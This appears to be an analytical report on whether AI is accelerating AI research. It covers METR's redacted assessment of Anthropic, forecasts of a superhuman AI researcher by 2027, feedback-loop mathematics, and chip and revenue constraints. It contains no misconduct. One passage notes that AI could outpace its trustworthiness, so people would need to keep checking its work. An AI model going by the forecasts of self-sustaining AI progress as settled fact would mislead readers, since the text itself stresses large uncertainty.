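The best-informed estimate of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

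METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
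| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year, 1.9 times the old pace. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

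METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

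METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

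### What the capability scores cover

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. METR warns that Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of these benchmarks.

Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on the abilities that matter for AI research. It extends METR's "time horizon" measure, which is the length of task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes people. That length had been doubling about every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and progress on some abilities remains exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue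 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

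This makes AECI a doubtful measure of how useful a model is in research. If Anthropic's recent gains are concentrated in checkable tasks, the growth rate of its scores may have doubled while the growth rate of the abilities that drive the loop rose by less. An AI researcher would also have to be good at designing evaluations.

### Was it a jump or a steeper trend?

Anthropic's scores jumped sharply in 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out a single leap followed by a return to the old pace, which would be a possible explanation if only the public models were considered. Including the internal models also raises the estimated acceleration, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards to METR's 1.9.

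Forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* to test a mixture of the two explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. If the steeper trend begins ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, the factor is 1.69. Both fits show an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's single change of slope. dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough that the pattern could be noise.

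Hiring could also explain the acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one named it as the biggest factor. But hiring can only cause an acceleration if it speeds up. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, which is no faster than the growth in total staff at leading companies between 2023 and 2025. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

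### The late reasoning-model objection

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread, nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's acceleration has the same cause as an earlier one at OpenAI. Epoch AI's analysis of its capability index shows that the best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Nostalgebraist splits the data by company and finds that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not change in 2024 but became about twice as steep in late 2025.

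Each company's progress sped up once, by about a factor of two. If coding agents had added a second speedup to the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as the original trend. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI.

OpenAI's history makes this a serious objection. Its progress stayed at the faster pace after 2024, and the agents of 2024 were too weak to explain the speedup. Evidently, a new training technique can double the pace for a long time without much help from AI. Anthropic may have taken longer to apply the technique at scale, although it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025.

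METR partly allows for this. It thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies only to the acceleration still under way in October 2026. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster trend, and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. METR was in a good position to compare these explanations because it saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each kind of training, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its conclusion.

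The internal models are little help in answering nostalgebraist, who accepts that the slope changed and disputes only the cause. Future data could be more useful, because Anthropic's trend should stay straight or flatten if one new technique explains the break, but steepen further if growing help from AI does.

Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that people who doubt AI supplied much extra research labour also have to revise their views. If they are right, the same research effort produced more progress than expected, which suggests higher returns to research effort. This follows only if the extra progress will continue, because a single unusually productive discovery can speed up progress for a year or two without making the next one easier to find.

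### A 1.7-fold speedup and a forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, combines METR's judgements that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. It concludes that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If AI accounts for 80% of the logarithm of a twofold acceleration, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Starting from a 1.9-fold acceleration gives 1.67.

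This was much faster than they had expected. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 below 4%. It is also five months ahead of AI 2027, their scenario of a rapid takeoff. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Several methods give dates close together:

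| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Runs of their full model that reach a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

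Research taste here means skill at choosing which experiments to run. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Most of these forecasts do not require a loop gain above one. The research taste method, for example, assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without further acceleration from automation. AI could fully automate research in 2027 because it was already close to doing so and was improving quickly, and progress could still slow afterwards.

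The full model includes feedback and gives the earliest date. Its runs that reach a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026 tend to be ones in which AI's contribution grows very quickly. When Lifland and colleagues also require the speedup to be only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecasts move later, because most of the runs that reach 1.7 grow faster than that. The forecast therefore depends on the earlier measurement as well as the latest one.

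### From faster progress to much faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become if AI has doubled the overall pace. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
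2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times.
3. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. To keep up the pace, researchers now need even more help, perhaps a tenfold uplift.

She means that a researcher would read, think and write ten times as fast, which is worth more than joining a team of ten. Her figure is well above the 3.5 needed for a doubling under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, because that rule leaves out the first and third steps. It is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff now report informally, though staff reports have overstated uplift before.

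Cotra expects each further improvement in AI to speed up researchers more. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her tenfold estimate doesn't show that it will compound, because it describes how much AI helps today and not how much the next improvement will add. Her third step also counts against compounding, since uplift has to grow just to keep the pace of progress constant.

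### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Cotra also compares METR's findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As she summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- Overall capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
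- AI automation plausibly explains this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate supports her view, but its interval extends well below two. One reason METR gives for doubt is that progress may have been unusually slow during its baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If so, the comparison overstates the acceleration.

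Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

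The threshold covers the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which METR had accused Anthropic in May of overlooking. However, the threshold measures speed, so a company could cross it with a gain well below one.

### The gain on a steady path

On a steady path, a speedup does determine the gain. Let e be the growth rate of effective compute, which combines better algorithms with larger training runs, and let e₀ be what that rate would be if AI did not help with research. If better algorithms and larger runs improve AI researchers equally, growth at rate e raises research effort at rate me. This adds rme, or Ge, to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so

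e = e₀ + Ge

The speedup S is e / e₀, which equals the familiar 1 / (1 − G). Solving for the gain gives

G = 1 − 1/S

A speedup of 1.7 implies a gain of 0.41, and a speedup of 2 implies a gain of 0.5. METR would not find an overall acceleration by a factor of 1.3 or 3 surprising. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speedups due to AI are 1.2 and 2.4, which imply gains of about 0.2 and 0.6.

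These results are similar to the estimates from multiplying the loop's parts together. But the agreement means little, because AI's contribution at Anthropic has probably not had time to settle.

### Why the inversion fails when AI's contribution is rising

Imagine three companies whose algorithms would triple in efficiency each year without AI, while their training compute quadruples each year. The rising-difficulty parameter, β, is 0.5, and each new model helps researchers immediately. At one company, AI raises research effort only once. At the other two, AI starts helping on a certain date, and every later improvement raises research effort further.

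| Loop gain | Time until progress is 1.7 times as fast | Speedup six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one increase in effort) | Immediate | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 20 months | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 3.4 |

When each company reaches a speedup of 1.7, the steady-path formula gives all three a gain of 0.41. This estimate is too high for the company with a single increase in effort, because rising difficulty will gradually return progress to its old pace. It is too low for the other two, because their research effort is still growing faster than the current pace of progress reflects.

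AI's contribution at Anthropic probably resembles the two companies where it is growing. Code output per person rose 3.2-fold between late 2025 and mid-2026, and METR attributes a larger share of the current acceleration to AI than of the acceleration in late 2025. But part of the growth may be a one-time adjustment, as staff learned to use coding agents and moved more chips to them, and that part would resemble the company with a gain of zero.

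### What a series of speedups would add

Two measurements show how fast the speedup is changing, which allows a correction. Let a be the rate at which the growth of algorithmic efficiency is itself rising, measured as the yearly change in the logarithm of its growth rate. The Jones law then gives

G = 1 − 1/S + a / (βe)

On a steady path, a is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If progress is still speeding up, the last term raises the estimate.

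The AI Futures Project's speedups of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November illustrate this. With the growth rates from the three-company example, algorithmic efficiency would have grown about fivefold a year in May and 17-fold a year in November. That makes *a* about 1.15. At a β of 0.5, the gain is 0.96, more than twice the steady-path estimate.

The estimated gain is very sensitive to β. It rises to 1.5 if β is 0.25 and falls to 0.68 if β is 1, the highest value β can take when the returns to research effort are 1. The estimate also depends heavily on the earlier measurement. If the speedup in May had been 1.4 instead of 1.2, the gain at a β of 0.5 would be 0.70.

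The claim that AI's share grew rests on METR's judgement that other causes mattered more at the start, not directly on its scores. METR fitted one straight line to the scores after October 2025, so its main estimate treats the new pace as constant. If the judgement is wrong and AI supplied the same share throughout, no correction is needed.

dprkay suspects that the single line hides a further change, and that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old pace only recently. The index may also make such a change hard to see. Benchmark designers respond to new models, and companies respond to new benchmarks, which could push the scores towards a straight line.

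A third or fourth speedup would help show whether the gain is above one. With other inputs growing steadily, the speedup keeps rising if it is, and levels off if the gain is below one. Researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from other causes each time, and date each model from when employees first got it rather than from its public release. They cannot treat published estimates such as 1.7 and 1.9 as successive speedups, because those re-estimate the same trend with more models.

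The latest score is not yet enough to tell these cases apart. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (4 December 2026) notes that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that gap is roughly three months of progress. A commenter said the new score was on trend.

Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. He changed his mind most about how much research labour each gain in capability adds, which now seems much larger to him.

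He also thinks that a doubled pace without faster growth in compute rules out the tightest compute bottlenecks. With equal weights, a substitution parameter of −1 caps the speedup of algorithmic progress at two, and Cotra's calculation already puts the speedup at or above that limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Looser bottlenecks could still appear later, and progress could slow if many new algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way".

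## Feedback through revenue, hardware and other laboratories

The software loop gain treats chips as an outside input, but earlier AI progress helps pay for them. A better model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, and the company spends the money on chips and training data that improve the next model. AI can also help engineers design better chips. If these loops are strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even with a software loop gain below one.

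Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates rest on qualitative arguments. A formal model of the combined loops followed in 2026.

### Sectors that improve one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of sectors, such as AI software and computer chips. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, but progress in one sector can make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

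A matrix of elasticities measures how strongly the sectors affect each other. Each entry is the percentage by which one sector's next improvement is larger when technology in another sector, or in the same one, is 1% better. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a mix of improvements without changing its proportions. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above one.

Here is a made-up example with two sectors:

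| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Next software improvement | 0.7% larger | 0.4% larger |
| Next chip improvement | 0.4% larger | 0.7% larger |

If software alone gets 1% better, its next improvement is only 0.7% larger, so its growth rate falls by 0.3%. The same happens to chips if chips alone get better. But if both get 1% better, the next improvement in each is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1% larger, which corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of 1.1, and both growth rates rise.

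If two sectors each have a gain below one, their combined gain is above one when the product of the two cross-links is larger than the product of the two shortfalls, the amounts by which each sector's gain falls below one. Here the cross-links give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the shortfalls give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If AI did nothing for chip research, one cross-link would be zero and the largest eigenvalue would drop to 0.7, however much chips helped software. Better chips have helped AI researchers for decades, so the open question is how much AI helps chip researchers. In this example, that link would have to be at least 0.225 for the combined gain to reach one.

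### The 13% threshold

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate their model with three kinds of data: labour's share of the economy and, for each technology sector, how quickly returns to research diminish and what share of tasks AI performs. If AI performed the same share of tasks in every sector, the economy's steady growth rate would double by the time that share reached 8%, and growth would become explosive at 13%. The multiplier 1/(1 − G) behaves similarly as the gain G approaches one.

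Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. Returns to research have historically diminished much less in chips than in other sectors.

In the best-known scenario from Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. As in the simpler models, the infinity is not literal, and they call the calculation illustrative.

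Both results depend on a Cobb-Douglas function, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. If AI's tasks have a weight of 13% in it, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises output sixfold, even though people do no more of the other tasks. With bottlenecks, AI labour would lose value as it became abundant, and the extra growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but then the speed of automation matters as well as its extent.

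An economy slightly above the threshold might also take many decades to explode, so reaching 13% would not imply that an explosion was close.

AI probably performs well over 13% of the tasks in some software teams, but there is little sign of this in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey did not count automated tasks, but it suggests that even 5% automation outside software may not come soon.

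### Three channels

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to AI companies. In their version, progress accelerates if three channels add up to more than one:

G + ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] + ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × [ε(A,E) + ε(A,K)] / β > 1

Here ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of output Y with respect to capability C, and the other elasticities are defined the same way. In the last bracket, A is the size of the next algorithmic improvement. The first channel is the software loop. In the second, output funds training compute T and data D, which raise capability directly. In the third, output funds experiment compute E and inference compute K to run AI researchers, and both lead to better algorithms.

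The condition needs five elasticities that the software loop does not:

- output with respect to capability
- capability with respect to training compute
- capability with respect to data
- algorithmic improvement with respect to experiment compute
- algorithmic improvement with respect to inference compute

It also assumes that 1% more output buys 1% more new chips and data. If capability does not affect output, the second and third channels disappear and the condition reduces to G > 1. The second channel does not involve algorithms, so if capability affects output strongly enough, that channel could sustain an acceleration without any help from AI in research.

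Output can mean either GDP or the revenue of one company. There is little direct evidence on how capability affects GDP, but Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop is already operating for a single company.

A rough upper estimate of the second channel is possible for a company. By their figures, one index point of capability corresponds to about 15% more training compute, so if each point raised the company's budget by more than 15%, this channel alone would exceed one. The best models gain about 14 points a year. The table uses that pace, leaves out data, and attributes all of a company's growth to better models. It is new arithmetic, not a published estimate:

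| Measure of the budget | Yearly growth | Increase per index point | Second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI company's revenue | 3 times | 8% | 0.51 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | 10% | 0.64 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12 times | 18% | 1.16 |

Even the lowest figure, 0.51, would bring the total above one when added to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' inputs imply for the software loop. But both numbers are probably too high. The 0.56 depends on Anthropic's staff having judged their own productivity correctly. The 0.51 doesn't account for other causes of revenue growth, such as customers finding new uses for models they already had. A company also gains customers by having a better model than its competitors, and that advantage disappears if everyone's models improve together. If better models caused half of the revenue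 growth, the second channel would be about 0.25. Adding one of the lower estimates for the software loop, 0.23, would bring the total to about half the threshold.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of the budget, because AI companies have funded most of their spending with investors' money. Investors respond to expected capability, so their money can arrive years before the revenue.

### Money grows faster than chips

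A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry cannot. The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the leading companies' budgets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the company's revenue, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest sites, and Epoch AI's other data cover spending and chips:

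| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 12 times |
| Anthropic's revenue, if the third quarter's pace continued | 4.6 times |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times |

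Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers get more of the benefit from better models and AI companies have less to spend on chips.

Chip scarcity weakens the loop further. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blames mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. Some of the extra revenue therefore went to higher prices instead of more computation.

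A leading company's computing power can still grow faster than the chip supply if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. At those rates, a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute would have all of it after eight years. The feedback through one company's revenue would weaken well before then, because the company would have to outbid everyone else for the remaining chips.

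Growth in the chip supply has slowed since 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than the number of chips, largely because newer chips are better at running them. The same spending can therefore pay for more AI researchers, which matters for the third channel.

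### Months for software, years for chips

A new algorithm can help researchers within months, but chips and data centres take much longer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Only about half of that spending falls before the end of 2030.

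If two loops each have a gain of 1.1, but one takes six months per cycle and the other three years, a small lead needs at least 3.6 years to double in the faster loop and 22 years in the slower one. Over the next year or two, AI progress therefore has little effect on the chip supply, and the software loop largely determines whether progress accelerates. Over a decade, the slower loops could matter more. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calibration, partly because the larger economic loops will be slower.

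Slow construction can also hold software back. Burtsev simulates a case in which his second capability milestone needs 100 times as much compute as his first. The delays depend on how much compute is available when software is ready for the first milestone. If there is eight times what that milestone needs, hardware never causes a delay. If there is twice what it needs, hardware delays the second milestone, and if there is only three-quarters, hardware delays both. He assumes that physical compute grows by only about 28% a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 18 years. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take five years, but nobody knows whether the chip supply can keep growing that fast.

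### Laboratories that learn from one another

AI laboratories also improve one another's research through published papers, shared software and staff who change employers. Burtsev describes this with a reproduction matrix. Its diagonal entries are the laboratories' own loop gains, and the other entries measure how much an advance at one laboratory raises research productivity at another, relative to the rising difficulty of research there. The group is above the threshold if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one.

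If three similar laboratories each have a gain of 0.6, and each also receives 0.25 from each of the other two, the largest eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. Together they can sustain an acceleration that none of them could sustain if cut off from the others.

Burtsev simulates three versions of such a network:

| Network | Research effort | Delay | Years to first milestone | Years from first to second |
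|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, the leader's own gain at one | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange, every laboratory below one | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition, every bloc below one | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Global competition reaches the first milestone soonest because it has the most research effort. Open exchange then takes the least time to get from the first milestone to the second, although it has the least effort and no single laboratory is above the threshold. Burtsev chose all these values to illustrate the mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts.

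A measurement at one laboratory can therefore mislead. A trial that gives some of Anthropic's researchers a better model would measure only Anthropic's own gain, which is 0.6 in the three-laboratory example. It would miss what other companies learn from Anthropic's results and what Anthropic later learns from them. In METR's comparison of Anthropic's progress over time, attributing the acceleration to Anthropic's own AI would overstate the company's own gain if ideas from other companies contributed.

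Transfer between laboratories counts as feedback only if it helps the recipient make further progress. A company that copies a leader's finished method catches up, but the leader gains nothing unless the company then discovers something the leader can use. As with software and chips, there is a loop only if help goes in both directions.

Most of the evidence is about how quickly followers catch up with the leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. That suggests capabilities spread quickly, though some followers may have made the same discoveries independently. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence to avoid helping its rivals, so it evidently thinks they could learn something useful. No one has yet measured how much the leading laboratories gain from one another.

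## Why the gain changes as progress continues

A measured loop gain describes how AI research responds to the next small improvement. The gain rises as AI takes over more of the research, and it falls as easy improvements run out or as the work that AI can't do becomes the constraint. Burtsev therefore treats the threshold as local, meaning that a gain above one today doesn't imply that capability will grow indefinitely.

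### Why automation raises the gain

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) traces AI's effect on a research field to the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. The share matters for the gain because a better model helps only with work that AI already does or can newly take over. If AI does a fifth of the work, making it 1% more productive raises research effort by about 0.2%. If it does three-fifths, the same improvement raises research effort by about 0.6%. The gain triples even though ideas are no easier to find.

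In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their August forecast for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get AI's contribution and assume that this contribution grows exponentially. With each doubling of the contribution, an uplift of 2 becomes 3, then 5, then 9.

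Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, which matches the date Lifland and colleagues report.

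The same run shows how the gain would change. The last two columns are new calculations using the forecasters' figure of 15 index points a year for the current pace, returns to research effort of 1, and a capability response of 6.5. The gains are too high because the calculations treat coding uplift as raising all research effort equally.

| Months after August 2026 | Coding uplift | Extra effort from the next index point | Loop gain |
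|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.5% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 3 | 7.4% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.9% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 17 | 10.4% | 0.68 |

The gain nearly doubles, but it can never exceed 0.72. Each index point raises AI's contribution by a constant percentage, and once AI contributes almost everything, each point raises total output by nearly that same percentage. Under these inputs, AI could take over coding in 2028 without progress ever becoming self-sustaining. With returns of 1.6 instead of 1, the gain would pass one at an uplift of about 7.5.

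The forecasters' full model removes this limit by letting the doubling time shorten as AI approaches the last coding tasks. They chose a curve on which AI eventually automates every coding task, because they find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some.

### What could break the uplift trend

The doubling time of AI's contribution is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview, about seven months later. AI's contribution, which is uplift minus 1, therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he defers to colleagues who think the growth is slower.

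The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median from a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different group. If staff always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But if 1.25 was right and the later figure should have been 2, AI's contribution grew fourfold rather than 12-fold, and the uncorrected doubling time rises from 2 months to 3.5.

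METR's survey of technical workers points to slower growth. A rise from 1.3 to 2 in a year means AI's contribution doubled about every seven months, which would move the date from May 2028 to early 2029. The respondents' prediction of 2.5 for the following year implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

The end point matters less, since replacing an uplift of 20 with 32, the median in the full model, adds only three and a half months. A reader of the forecast asked the more basic question of why any speedup should mean that a company can do without people. If engineers are indispensable for 5% of the original work and AI makes the rest instantaneous, uplift reaches 20, but the company still needs the engineers.

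Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck. If AI gets better at technical work faster than it becomes trustworthy, people will have to keep checking its work, and the trend will slow. Before the forecasters shortened their forecasts in November 2026, their median dates for automated coding ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

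### Growth spurts

AI can also speed up one part of model training until another part limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe this with two sub-algorithms whose compute costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps improve the second sub-algorithm but not the first. As the second needs fewer resources, it makes up a smaller share of the total used, and further improvements to it matter less.

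Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, 90 for the step AI can improve and 10 for the other, which stays the same. Let s be the share of the cost that goes on AI's step. Making that step 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by s%, so the boost to the growth rate through the loop is λms%. Two things reduce the growth rate: rising difficulty lowers it by β%, and the shrinking share lowers it by another (1 − s)%. The gain is therefore

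G = λms / (β + 1 − s)

With λm = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain would be 2 if AI could improve everything. In this example it starts at 1.5 and falls quickly:

| Cost of AI's step | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Share of cost | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 1 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 45 | 55 | 1.8 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 40 | 2.5 | 75% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 9.1 | 9% | 0.06 |

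Progress accelerates until overall efficiency has improved 2.5-fold, then slows as efficiency approaches its limit of 10. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It stalls unless AI also starts to speed up work on the other step. They expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with new model designs, which cost more to test.

Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A kernel, the low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip, can at most double in speed if it already runs at 50% efficiency. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster. Starting from 50%, three speedups of that size would bring a kernel to 93%, and a fourth would be impossible. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

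### The apple-picking model

AI may also use up the improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low ones. If h is the share within the robot's reach, and p and a measure how much searching people and AI have done, then

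share of apples left = e^(−p) × (1 − h + h × e^(−a))

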